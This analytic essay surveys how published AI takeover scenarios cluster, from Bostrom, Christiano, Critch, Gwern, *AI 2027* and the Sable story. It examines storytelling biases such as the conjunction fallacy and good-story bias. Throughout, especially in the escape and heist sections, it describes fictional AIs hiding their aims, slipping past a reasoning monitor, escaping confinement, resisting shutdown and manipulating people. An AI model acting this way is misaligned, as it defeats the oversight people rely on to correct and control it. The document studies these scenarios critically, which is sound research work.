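# How storytelling, genre and advocacy shape which AI takeover scenarios get written

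## Which AI takeover stories exist and which are missing

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems with goals that humans would not endorse make the most consequential decisions about the future. A takeover scenario is a concrete account of how this could happen, whether its author offers it as a forecast, an illustration or fiction. Researchers, forecasters, novelists and journalists have written many such scenarios, ranging in length from a paragraph to a book. The AI systems in them are nearly always misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers or users did not intend.

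The definition depends on who ends up making the decisions, so it includes nonviolent outcomes and excludes some catastrophes. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an explainer for a general audience, begins its list with nuclear war and engineered disease. In both entries, the danger comes mainly from people who use AI against other people, and no AI takes over. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes another case outside the definition, in which humans lose control but no AI gains it.

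Published scenarios use a few familiar combinations of features. In the most common one, a single AI system hides its aims, escapes from its developers, prepares in secret and then wins all at once. But the speed of a takeover, the number of systems involved and whether people know what is happening could each vary separately, at least in principle. The scenario space is the set of all combinations of such features, and a sparse region is a part of it with few or no stories. Why these regions have so few stories is an open question, and the answer matters to anyone who uses scenarios to decide which dangers to prepare for.

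### Forecasts, illustrations, parables and entertainment

Readers often take any takeover scenario for a prediction, and many are nothing of the kind.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast whose stated goal is predictive accuracy. It narrates the arrival of superhuman AI period by period, with two alternative endings, and draws on trend extrapolations, wargames and expert feedback. The story form still misleads a little, because a narrative has to pick one path, and even the most likely path can be improbable. The year 2027 was the authors' single most likely date for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), but their median estimates were somewhat later.

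An illustration shows that the steps of an argument can fit together in at least one possible world. In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, Clymer says he does not expect progress to be as fast as he portrays. He describes the story as neither a prediction nor pure fantasy, and calls it his "worst nightmare". An impossible step would refute the story, but two years without a takeover would not.

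A parable teaches a lesson, and nobody checks whether its events could really happen. AI researchers use the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat, to illustrate objectives that omit something the wisher cares about. Entertainment, such as the film *The Terminator*, has to hold an audience but doesn't have to offer a view about the future.

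Actual texts mix these purposes. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern's 2022 short story about an AI nicknamed Clippy, *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, is filled with links to technical papers. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which shares several authors with *AI 2027*, fits none of the four labels. It describes itself as primarily a recommendation and claims predictive value only for what would follow if governments adopted the plan. The label affects how much evidence a repeated plot provides. Ten independent forecasts of a secret escape would at least show that ten forecasters find one likely, but the same plot in ten parables would show very little.

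### Seven scenarios and nine variables

In 2021 Clarke and Martin compared seven scenarios that AI safety researchers were discussing. In the best known, "brain in a box", a lone AI becomes superintelligent very quickly in a world much like the present one, and nobody can stop it afterwards. This scenario is familiar from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which also contains many others. In Flash Economy, by the researcher Andrew Critch, several AIs become superintelligent within months, each comes to run an industry, and together they divide up the planet.

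The remaining five involve no sudden jump. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two of them in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. In part one, society hands more and more work to systems that pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as fewer reported crimes, until human wishes have little influence on what happens. In part two, training leaves systems with some unrelated goal, and they seek influence to achieve it, behaving obediently while they are weak and escaping human control during a crisis. In Christiano's later *Another (Outer) Alignment Failure Story*, systems learn to keep the world looking good on their sensors and eventually seize the sensors. In Critch's Production Web, an economy of automated companies maximises output until it has used up the drinking water and oxygen that people need. Daniel Kokotajlo, later a lead author of *AI 2027*, described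 a smoother course, in which many systems share the economy until one gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody else can stop it from taking control.

Clarke and Martin listed nine variables on which such stories can differ:

- Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In Flash Economy this takes several months.
- The number of systems that end up in power makes a scenario unipolar (one) or multipolar (many). Production Web is multipolar, since no single company's AI runs the whole.
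- The type of misalignment is outer if the training objective was wrong from the start, and inner if training left the system with some other goal. A policing system that discourages victims from reporting crimes is faithfully pursuing a bad objective, whereas one that cares above all about not being shut down has picked up a goal nobody set.
- Agency is the degree to which a system has large-scale aims and carries out long plans by itself. An AI that buys computing hardware in order to outgrow its rivals has a great deal of it.
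- Generality is the range of tasks a system can do. A program that only designs proteins is narrow, however good its proteins are.
- Competitive pressure is the incentive to deploy a risky system so as not to fall behind. In Flash Economy, states that try to slow down drop out of economic contention within two years.
- The point of irreversibility is when, and through what, people lose the ability to take control back. Brain in a box passes that point once the AI has rapidly improved itself to superintelligence, whereas part one of Christiano's essay has no identifiable moment of this kind.
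- Similarity between systems matters where there are many. If a thousand of them are copies of one trained model, a flaw in one is a flaw in all.
- Coordination is whether the systems cooperate or fight. The AIs of Flash Economy agree on a partition of the Earth to avoid conflict.

The first three were enough to tell the seven stories apart. Two others, agency and generality, did not vary, because all seven scenarios involve highly agentic, highly general systems. Clarke and Martin asked for more stories about systems that are agentic but narrow, which they thought people had hardly discussed. But they set aside takeover by AI without agency as implausible, because such a system is by definition worse than people at planning.

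The variables also depend on one another. A slow story needs strong competitive pressure or repeated poor decisions to explain why people keep deploying dangerous systems for years. A fast story can omit that explanation, but its AI must be able to take over starting with almost no resources. Some combinations therefore require more assumptions than others.

### Thirteen scenarios, coded

The literature has grown since 2021. The second part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, follows an AI called Sable that escapes from its developer and eventually kills everyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes economies, cultures and states that come to rely less on people and so become less responsive to them.

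Two texts extend the range of takeover stories. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) reworks *AI 2027* with three American companies almost level in the race and a misaligned AI, Agent-4, that resists its shutdown. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it, allies itself with a Chinese system, and offers its services to governments around the world. Stock (2026) is much calmer and argues in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* that a superintelligence would have no need to remove or enslave people, because they are useful to it and already defer to it.

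The table compares these works with the older ones. The coding is this reference's own, and their authors might dispute it. "Slow" means without a sudden jump in ability. "Concealed" means that the systems hide their aims from the people who could stop them until it is too late to do so. Allies are "duped" if they do not know what they are helping with. Cells that a careful reader might fill in differently have a question mark.

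| Scenario | Speed | Systems in power | Aims | Human allies | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, 2014 | fast | one | concealed | duped | extinction |
| Christiano, *What Failure Looks Like*, part 1, 2019 | slow | many | open (?) | willing | gradual loss of control, some people survive (?) |
| Christiano, *What Failure Looks Like*, part 2, 2019 | slow | many | concealed | none (?) | sudden loss of control in a crisis |
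| Kokotajlo, soft takeoff, 2019 | slow (?) | one | concealed (?) | its developers (?) | decisive victory |
| Critch, Production Web, 2021 | slow | many | open | willing | gradual extinction |
| Critch, Flash Economy, 2021 | fast | many | concealed (?) | willing | gradual extinction |
| Gwern, Clippy, 2022 | fast | one | concealed | few or none (?) | extinction |
| Clymer, 2025 | fast | one | concealed | duped (?) | decisive victory, a few survivors (?) |
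| Kulveit and colleagues, *Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025 | slow | many | open | willing | gradual, permanent loss of influence |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027*, race ending, 2025 | fast | one (?) | concealed | duped | extinction |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, Sable, 2025 | fast | one | concealed | duped and paid | extinction |
| AI Futures Project, competing AIs, 2026 | fast | many | open (?) | willing | negotiated division of space |
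| Stock, 2026 | slow | many (?) | open | willing | people kept because they are useful |

Several cells are doubtful, and coding them differently could change the overall pattern. Kokotajlo's soft takeoff is slow only in that it has no sudden jumps, since progress is still much faster than today's. The outline also leaves open how much the winning system hides. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems jointly build a successor, so the label "one" fits the end but not most of the plot. The systems in part one of Christiano's essay make their metrics look good, which a stricter coder could call concealment. In Flash Economy, the AIs shape the news in their own favour, which is milder than hiding a plot.

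The cell for the competing AIs of 2026 is the hardest to fill in, because Agent-4's misalignment is only partly public. The American government announces that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and orders it shut down. Over a dozen states, including Brazil and India, then begin using it anyway, cautiously at first, and some later give it control of weapons targeting. But Agent-4 also sows doubt about the American verdict, and it makes a secret deal that leaves a quarter of space to the aligned American system and its human allies. In Stock's row, the doubt is instead whether an AI that people gladly serve has goals they would not endorse.

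The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* has no row because power stays with a small group of humans. In the AI Futures Project's summary, an oversight committee of company leaders and officials commands an aligned superintelligence. *AI 2040* has no row either, because it describes how governments avert a takeover.

### The crowded combinations

Speed, number of systems and openness have two values each, which gives eight combinations. Nine of the thirteen stories fall into two of these. Five are fast, unipolar and concealed (Bostrom, Gwern, Clymer, *AI 2027* and Sable), and four are slow, multipolar and open (Christiano's part one, Production Web, *Gradual Disempowerment* and Stock). Four other combinations have one story each. No story covers the last two, in which a single system whose bad aims are public knowledge rises either fast or slowly.

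The count is rough because the sample consists of prominent texts in English, mostly from one research community, and the coding relies on one set of judgements. Recoding Kokotajlo's soft takeoff story as open would fill one empty combination and leave another empty. The two clusters are more reliable, because changing any one uncertain coding would not break up either of them. Finer distinctions would make the empty combinations less informative. Adding three kinds of ally and three kinds of ending would raise the number of combinations to 72, and thirteen stories would leave at least 59 of them empty whatever their authors had chosen.

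Stories in the larger cluster have a clear villain, an agent with a goal and a plan whom readers can blame for the harm. *A Friendly Face*, a story about one company's new virtual assistant, starts from the same premises, as does much academic argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) reconstructs the usual argument for the risk in five steps. People cannot specify exactly what they want from an AI. Almost any goal gives the AI reason to preserve itself and gather resources. It may improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. When people notice that it is not doing what they meant and try to correct it, it resists. By then it can outwit them. Adding a date and a company name to each step produces something close to the standard story. This suggests that the plot and the argument developed together, but it doesn't show which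 of them shaped the other.

The other cluster consists of diffuse failures, in which humans lose control to many systems and institutions without any single agent planning it. Specialists have written about these repeatedly, but the wider public seems to know them less well, judging by one headline. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) is about gradual disempowerment.

Researchers who classify risks make a similar distinction. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adopts the International AI Safety Report's contrast between passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions under competitive pressure or out of trust, and active loss of control, in which AI systems work against oversight. The paper concentrates on AI that seeks power, on the grounds that this version has the most severe and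 least reversible consequences. That is a sensible way to choose a research topic, but it means that the attention a scenario receives is a poor guide to how probable its investigators think it is.

Endings vary even less than plots. No row in the table ends with people regaining control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) divides incidents into those where regaining control is "extremely costly" and those where it is impossible. Only the first kind calls for a plan to contain the system and recover, so the best-known stories leave out the ending that would be most useful to emergency planners.

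### Four sparse regions

The details of these sketches were invented for this reference to show what a story in each region might contain, not to suggest that such a story is likely.

In the first scenario, people keep using a system they know is misaligned. A company's audits show that its model prioritises the growth of its own data centres over its customers' instructions. The finding makes the front pages, but payrolls, drug licensing and air traffic control already depend on the model, and nobody can name a replacement. Ten years later, the model decides where power stations are built, and although everyone knows why, no political party campaigns to switch it off.

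Agent-4's host governments come nearest to this, yet they can tell themselves that the Americans lied. In the sketch nobody is in any doubt.

Kokotajlo's soft takeoff is a forerunner of the slow takeover by one system, but it still ends in a sprint and a decisive victory. In a story without that ending, a single model could become the common standard for contracts, credit and research funding over thirty years, much as one operating system once ran most office computers, without ever making a sudden leap in ability. Each year its preferences would settle a few more questions by precedent and leaving it would become harder, until a parliament that voted to leave could not do so.

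In another scenario, people reverse the takeover. A set of logistics systems gains control of one country's ports, fuel and electricity and uses them to govern for fourteen months. Neighbouring states shut down their own copies of the systems, rebuild the controls by hand and restore the government, but the effort causes a deep recession and tens of thousands of deaths.

The last gap is takeover by a narrow system, which Clarke and Martin had pointed out themselves. In a follow-up to their comparison, they outlined a version in which an AI not much more capable than its rivals has one strong advantage, such as skill at manipulation or a specific deadly technology. A story might follow a sales program that cannot write code or plan a battle but can talk almost anyone into almost anything. It starts with procurement officers because they sign the largest orders. Within a year, ministers consult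 it before every vote, so it can influence the orders they give to the far more capable systems in their defence departments.

The same follow-up varied other assumptions to produce a series of compounding disasters, a war between automated armies, and a Production Web whose members defraud and finally attack one another. Generating a premise for an empty region therefore takes little effort, though turning it into a coherent story may be harder.

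### Two explanations

The competing-AIs scenario's main author had this difficulty while drafting. He tried one ending without the treaty-enforcing AI he had borrowed from *AI 2027*, and another in which that AI upheld the interests of many nations. Both had problems, and he ended up with something close to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. He wrote that he did not know whether the cause was his lack of imagination or "some genuinely interesting feature of reality".

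According to the plausibility explanation, stories across the whole literature cluster because the other combinations are unlikely or incoherent, and authors who think hard about takeover reach the same few scenarios for the same good reasons. The selection explanation is that stories cluster because of who writes them, for whom and in what form, so an unwritten combination may be as probable as a famous one.

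## Why a good story seems more probable than it is

The plausibility explanation relies on the judgement of the people who write takeover scenarios. If they leave out a combination because it seems far-fetched, their agreement is evidence that it is improbable only if the things that seem far-fetched to them tend to be improbable. Psychologists have found several ways in which such judgements go wrong, and most of them favour accounts that are concrete, causally connected and easy to picture, as good stories are.

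Because nobody can look up the probability of an AI takeover, people estimating it tend to judge something easier, such as how readily the events come to mind or how well they fit together, and treat the answer as a probability. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls this attribute substitution in *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice*. Writers are presumably as prone to this as readers, since a scene that was easy to write may also seem likely to happen.

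### Good-story bias

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) started from the supposition that people's sense of which futures are realistic comes partly from films, television and novels. If so, people will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories, because they have seen those most often. He called this good-story bias. As an example, he noted that hardly any films show humankind suddenly going extinct without warning and without another civilisation taking its place. He thought such an extinction might be much more probable than human heroes driving off an army of robots, but it would be no fun to watch, so people may dismiss it as too far-fetched to take seriously.

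The bias can therefore lead people to overlook dangers as well as imagine them. Bostrom suggested shifting some credence from dramatic hypotheses to boring ones, and thought this might raise the total probability of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The second claim is less secure than the first, because the boring futures include some without any catastrophe, such as one in which AI progress stalls and regulators cope well enough.

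Correcting for this bias doesn't clearly favour either of the two crowded clusters of takeover stories. A slow loss of influence to many systems is harder to film than an escape, which is a reason to take diffuse failures more seriously. But a fast takeover by one AI can also make a dull story. If everyone dies before anyone suspects anything, there is no breakout, investigation or near miss, and the story takes about a paragraph to tell.

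Bostrom did not measure the bias, and he described the data on how people misjudge risks as ambiguous. The closest evidence concerns news rather than fiction. Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* describes research from the late 1970s in which people estimated how often various things kill. They ranked homicide above diabetes and thought accidents killed as many people as disease, which actually kills about 16 times as many. Their errors correlated with selective reporting of deaths in two newspapers, at 0.85 and 0.89. This fits Bostrom's supposition, but the correlation does not prove that the newspapers caused the errors, and people presumably trust newspapers more than films.

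### The conjunction rule

Probability theory sets a limit on how likely a detailed story can be. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A),

because P(B given A) is at most 1. Each detail that an author adds to a scenario either lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged.

People often judge a detailed story to be more probable than one of its own parts. Amos Tversky and Kahneman documented this error, the conjunction fallacy, in *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983). One of their tests used 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations.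 The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent, more than three times as high, for the invasion and suspension together.

Students made the same kind of error when Tversky and Kahneman asked them to estimate the probability of a flood in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Their average estimate was 2.2 percent when no cause was given, but 3.1 percent when the flood was caused by an earthquake in California.

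In his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argues that the forecasters could not have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion", because each group saw only one of the two statements. For the same reason, no single forecaster gave contradictory estimates. The inconsistency is between the groups, and it shows how much a plausible cause adds to an estimate when people don't also see the outcome stated alone. Readers of a takeover scenario usually don't see the outcome stated alone either.

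Much of the effect comes from the causal link. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's tests, 58 percent of students said that a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and to have had a heart attack than just to have had a heart attack. Only 29 percent made this error when the age described a second, unrelated man. Motives have a similar effect. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked possible findings by likelihood. Only 23 percent ranked his having killed an employee above his being a drug addict, but 50 percent did so when the statement added that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police.

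A takeover story about a scheming AI gives the AI motives throughout. The AI hides its goal because its developers would otherwise retrain it, and it copies itself elsewhere because they might shut it down. These may be good reasons, and having a good reason for an action makes the action more probable. But the AI taking an action for a particular reason cannot be more probable than the AI taking that action for any reason at all.

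The errors can also affect what people will pay for protection. Yudkowsky cites a 1993 experiment in which business students about to travel to Bangkok were willing to pay the most for the narrowest terrorism insurance. Different groups priced each policy, and the average was $17.19 for cover on the flight home, $13.90 for both flights and $7.44 for the whole trip.

### Ten steps at 80 percent

Suppose a company trains a system with a goal nobody intended. The system hides the goal, and the company's tests miss it. The system copies itself to outside computers, goes unnoticed there, earns money and hires people who don't know whom they are working for. They build it a weapon, and the system strikes before any government reacts and keeps the power stations running afterwards.

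That makes ten steps. If each has an 80 percent chance of happening once all the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole story is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or about 11 percent. A reader could find every step likely and still be wrong to expect the story. For the whole to be as likely as not, each step would need a probability of about 93 percent.

The calculation can also give a total that is far too low if someone estimates each step as though it were independent of the others and then multiplies. A system that can fool its developers is probably also good at escaping notice elsewhere, so the fifth step is more likely once the second and third have happened.

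### Imagining and unpacking

Picturing an event can make it seem more likely, even without an argument for it. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but it had no effect on their predictions of the team's record. Students who also had to explain the imagined event answered no differently from those who only imagined it, so imagining seems to be enough by itself, at least for some predictions.

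In an exercise closer to scenario writing, the psychologist Philip Tetlock had political experts work through many ways in which Canada might break up. He ran a similar exercise on the Japanese economy. This technique, called unpacking, replaces a general possibility with specific routes to it, such as Quebec seceding and Alberta then seeking closer ties with the United States. According to a summary in Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for the different outcomes added up to about 100 percent before the exercise, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158 percent. The experts had also become less accurate, because they had raised their estimates for events that never happened. Open-minded specialists in the subject made the largest errors, while experts committed to one big theory were protected by their tendency to dismiss odd hypotheticals.

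Many people who write takeover scenarios would count as open-minded specialists. They have unpacked the secret escape repeatedly and in detail, while the sparse regions have hardly more than a sentence each. If Tetlock's result carries over, the escape will seem more probable than it should relative to the rest, and the next author who wants to be realistic will write another escape. Selection could then produce the clustering even if every author sincerely chose the plot that seemed most plausible. Filling the sparse regions with vivid stories would not fully correct this, because those scenarios would also come to seem more probable than they are.

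Dismissing a scenario out of hand is also risky. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) studied how professional observers of world politics reason about history. Those who had strong theoretical commitments and preferred settled explanations were more likely to reject the idea that events they had already explained could easily have gone differently.

### Fictional evidence

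People who know that a story is invented can still reason from it as if it had happened. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, complained that attempts to discuss advanced AI usually began with someone mentioning *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Viewers treat the plot as a historical case, as though an AI had once started a nuclear war on another planet and might do the same here, even though few of them take the films for prophecies.

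He thought the most damaging effect was that people who borrow other authors' imaginations stop using their own. He also objected that fiction has no way to express uncertainty. A novelist cannot give the hero a titanium sword with 30 percent probability and a crowbar with 20 percent. The author has to choose, and people then refer to all the choices by one short label, such as "the *Matrix* scenario". Asking whether that scenario will come true skips the harder work of finding out which possibilities deserve attention. It also directs the discussion to who would win a war between humans and machines, and away from the different kinds of mind that people might build.

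Yudkowsky caught himself treating fiction as evidence. Someone had argued that linking brains to computers would not make people much more intelligent, and cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a man who did not exist. He allowed that the way Vinge wrote the character could be evidence, but only as a hint of what Vinge believed.

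A film is not evidence that AI systems will turn on people, and Yudkowsky's insistence that such questions be argued on their own merits implies that resemblance to a film is not evidence against it either. Someone who dismisses a secret escape as science fiction is also using films to judge how likely it is. Resemblance can still matter in a more limited way. If an author would have written an escape plot whatever the facts were, because films had made it familiar, then the author's choice is only weak evidence of how likely an escape is, though it doesn't make an escape less likely.

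### What detail is good for

*Scenario analysis and political science* (Oxford University Press, 2016) defends scenarios as aids to thinking. At a 2006 workshop in Geneva, scholars and policymakers heard a scenario in which a financial crisis began in the United States and caused a global recession. Many called it impossible or a waste of time, but something very similar happened two years later. The anecdote shows that experts can dismiss a real danger too quickly. It doesn't show that scenarios are usually right, because people rarely retell the ones that experts were right to dismiss.

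Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but warned against using them as the main tool for estimating probability. A scenario also makes hidden assumptions visible. The claim "AI could take over" gives a critic little to examine, whereas a writer who has an AI rent servers has to explain who pays for them and why the provider doesn't notice. The details are therefore more than decoration, but they still inflate estimates, because the passage that lets a specialist check a step also helps everyone else picture the outcome.

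Labelling a scenario as merely plausible may not help much. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire (2025) asked people in a simulated planning exercise for values that represented extreme outcomes. The answers did not differ significantly between people asked for "plausible" values and those asked for "probable" ones.

A different defence against the ten-step calculation is that 11 percent is the probability of one story, while the probability of takeover is the combined probability of all the stories that end in takeover. If five such stories exclude one another and each has a probability of 11 percent, the chance that one of them happens is 55 percent. Yudkowsky makes this point about human extinction, which could happen in many ways, including some that nobody has foreseen. He adds that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one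 of several unlikely things will happen, and that a list of alternatives makes "an awkward and unpoetic-sounding prophecy".

The defence works only for someone who is making a claim about the whole class and has reason to think the other routes exist. One vivid example is not enough reason. People who expect no takeover can use the same defence. Tversky and Kahneman observed that scenarios make a plan seem more likely to succeed than it is, because success takes a series of likely steps, while failure can happen in many ways that are each unlikely. An AI's plan to seize power can fail in many ways, and so can a company's plan to contain the AI. An author who writes out only one of the two plans makes that plan look too reliable.

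Good-story bias remains a problem for both defences. Checking the steps of published scenarios cannot reveal the scenarios that were never published, and an estimate of the total probability of takeover will be too low if it counts only the routes that somebody found worth writing about.

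## Escape, heist and thriller plots

The takeovers in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Gwern's Clippy story and the Sable chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are all fast, unipolar and concealed. They also share a plot in which the AI breaks out of confinement and prepares in secret until nobody can stop it. Stories about prison breaks and bank robberies follow much the same order of events. An author who adopts this plot settles several questions about how a takeover could happen, perhaps without meaning to take a view on them.

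Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, called this the classic takeover and broke it down into five choices. The AI wins a decisive strategic advantage, and it cooperates with people until it is very capable. It becomes capable through an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the improvement of AI. It escapes, though its developers could have released it voluntarily instead, and it acts alone. Sotala thought most discussion of AI risk had used this one scenario, so other routes were easy to miss and critics could fairly complain about how many details had to hold.

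Policy writers use the plot too. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how the US federal government could detect and respond to AI threats, describes a system that wins the trust of company executives by producing research breakthroughs, accumulates resources and influence, and then attempts a takeover. The paper offers this scenario as an illustration and calls it "quite unlikely" on its own. The system doesn't need to escape, because the executives trust it and keep using it as it grows more powerful.

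### Six stages

The full plot has six stages, each with its own assumptions about secrecy, speed, the number of systems and the competence of the people involved.

- Confinement means that the developers run the AI on computers they control and limit its contact with the outside world. They must already think it dangerous or valuable, and there is usually only one of it. If a company has connected its model to the Internet and sold it to millions of customers, the model has little to break out of.
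- Hidden ability means that the AI is better at something than its developers know. Either it hides the ability on purpose, or it improves so quickly that their tests lag behind.
- Escape depends on a lapse by the people guarding the AI. This stage relies on human incompetence more than any other, since the AI usually has few resources of its own yet.
- Gathering resources works only if banks, cloud providers and the police each see a small part of what is happening and never compare notes. It also helps if no other AI is hunting for the intruder or competing for the same hardware.
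- Secret preparation requires everyone who could stop the AI to stay ignorant until it is ready. Each extra month gives them another chance to find out, so an author who wants readers to believe in the secret has a reason to keep this stage short. A short stage needs a fast takeoff.
- The reveal requires the first open attempt to succeed, preferably in a world where no weaker AI has already tried and put everyone on guard.

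The underlying argument doesn't require these plot elements. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), people build an AI that can improve itself, and its improvement leads to one or more superintelligences that gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity. None of these steps involves a box, an escape or a secret, and there can be more than one system.

### Four versions

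*Superintelligence* (2020), an online summary of Bostrom's chapter, describes his four phases of an AI takeover. In the pre-criticality phase, the AI depends on human programmers. The recursive self-improvement phase begins once the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and by the end the AI is strongly superintelligent. During covert preparation, it makes a long-term plan and may hide its intentions so that the programmers don't shut it down. In the last phase, overt implementation, it is powerful enough to pursue its goals openly.

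An online profile, *Nick Bostrom* (2018), describes more of the plot. The AI pretends to have modest abilities and manipulates people into making changes that free it from its isolation. It pays people online who don't know what they are helping with, and breaks into computer systems to gather resources. Bostrom emphasises that a superintelligence would not make a plan with weaknesses that humans could detect. If he is right, investigators in a realistic story could not catch the AI during its covert preparation. But the same premise makes the story hard to criticise, since a defender can answer any objection to a step by saying that the AI would have thought of a better one.

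The physicist Max Tegmark opens *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story in which the AI stays confined and people carry out the heist. Nautilus published an extract as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017). In it, a secretive group inside a company, the Omega Team, launches an AI called Prometheus on a Friday morning. Prometheus is slightly worse than its makers at programming AI systems but vastly faster, and by nightfall it is good enough to earn money from online piecework. Fearing a breakout, the Omegas keep it off the Internet. They also don't sell computer games, because they could not confine software running on customers' machines. Instead, they sell animated series through shell companies, which bring in over $100 million a day within three months. They then expand into technology and news, using their firms and channels to weaken national governments, and an alliance they control gradually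 becomes a world government.

People are still making the decisions when the extract ends, so this is not an AI takeover. (Tegmark returns to the story later in the book and, according to SuperSummary, gives it a more sinister turn.) A heist plot therefore doesn't need a misaligned AI. Here the Omegas have the hidden aims, and the dupes are thousands of employees who have never heard of Prometheus. The tale also distinguishes how fast an AI improves from how fast it can be used to take over the world, which are easy to confuse. Prometheus improves enormously over a weekend, but the takeover takes years.

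Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* fits a successful AI takeover into about a month. A researcher at an invented company, MoogleBook, starts a routine experiment and goes out to the bars. Overnight, the AI makes a lucky leap in ability. It reads an old text about a treacherous AI called Clippy, suspects that it might be Clippy, and starts behaving as Clippy would. It copies itself to an outside computer, steals cryptocurrency, rents hardware and spreads to about a billion devices. LevAIthan, a much larger AI at a national laboratory, notices and tells its overseers to push the big red button. They don't have the authority to do that, so they start a second run to rule out a false alarm, and Clippy destroys LevAIthan while they wait. About a week after the experiment began, Clippy has trained a far more capable successor.

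In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a company tests its AI, Sable, on hard mathematical problems, using a new technique that makes it more capable the more hardware it runs on. The company is fairly careful. The run will last 16 hours, a smaller AI monitors Sable's reasoning, and only a weaker version will go on sale. Sable forms plans that the monitor misses, and its aims carry over to the weaker version. Copies of that version find one another, set up a larger Sable outside the company's control, and collect money, hardware and human helpers, some of whom believe Sable is their boyfriend. Sable also sabotages rival companies. It still needs people to maintain the data centres, so it does not kill everyone yet, and it puts off full superintelligence because it isn't sure that a successor would share its goals. Instead, it releases a disease, and people give it more and more computing power to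 search for cures. Eventually it becomes superintelligent and no longer needs anyone, and humanity dies.

The stories differ on when the AI escapes, and whether it does at all. Bostrom's AI is already superintelligent when it enters covert preparation, Clippy escapes when it can barely run on the hardware it finds, and Prometheus never leaves. In all three, only one AI matters and outsiders don't know about it.

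Yudkowsky and Soares say in *One Extinction Scenario*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that their story is not a prediction and that many other paths lead to the same outcome. If so, the outcome cannot explain why the published scenarios resemble one another so closely.

### What a thriller needs

A thriller usually has a secret, a deadline, a crucial decision and a small cast. The four texts have most of these, but that alone doesn't show that their writers had thrillers in mind.

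Keeping Prometheus secret creates suspense because readers know about it and most of the characters do not. If the Omegas had announced it on its first day, Tegmark would have had to write about parliamentary hearings, lawsuits and a government seizing the computers.

Gwern marks the deadline with headings that run from "1 Second" to "1 Month", followed by "1 Year", "1 Decade" and "1 Century" with no text under them. Sable's deadline is the end of a 16-hour test, after which the company will switch off most of the hardware that made it so capable.

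In Gwern's story, Clippy makes its crucial decision just after escaping, when it doesn't know whether anyone has noticed. If nobody has, it would have a better chance of success by lying low for years or even decades, but if somebody has, there is only one copy to destroy. Clippy decides to move fast, which the narrator calls an understandable mistake but the biggest it would ever make. With better information, Clippy would have sat quietly on a rented server for ten years. That scenario might be more frightening, but it would make a much duller story.

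IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that the literature on AI risk favours swift, dramatic moves and overlooks how much an AI that doesn't age could gain from patience. Whether an AI hides and how fast it acts are therefore separate choices, and a well-hidden AI has less reason to hurry.

A small cast is hardest to justify when many companies are building AI. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes several ideas that are often conflated under the word "takeoff". Progress can be fast without breaking from the previous trend, leaving one group far ahead, or involving any system that improves itself. A story about a fast but evenly spread takeoff would have to follow dozens of systems at once, so writers usually make one system special. Clippy comes from a fairly small experiment, perhaps a hundredth of LevAIthan's size, and readers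 may wonder why none of the larger models of its day took over first. Gwern attributes this to luck. In the Sable story, the new technique is an additional assumption that lets a single AI suddenly pull ahead in a world of competing companies.

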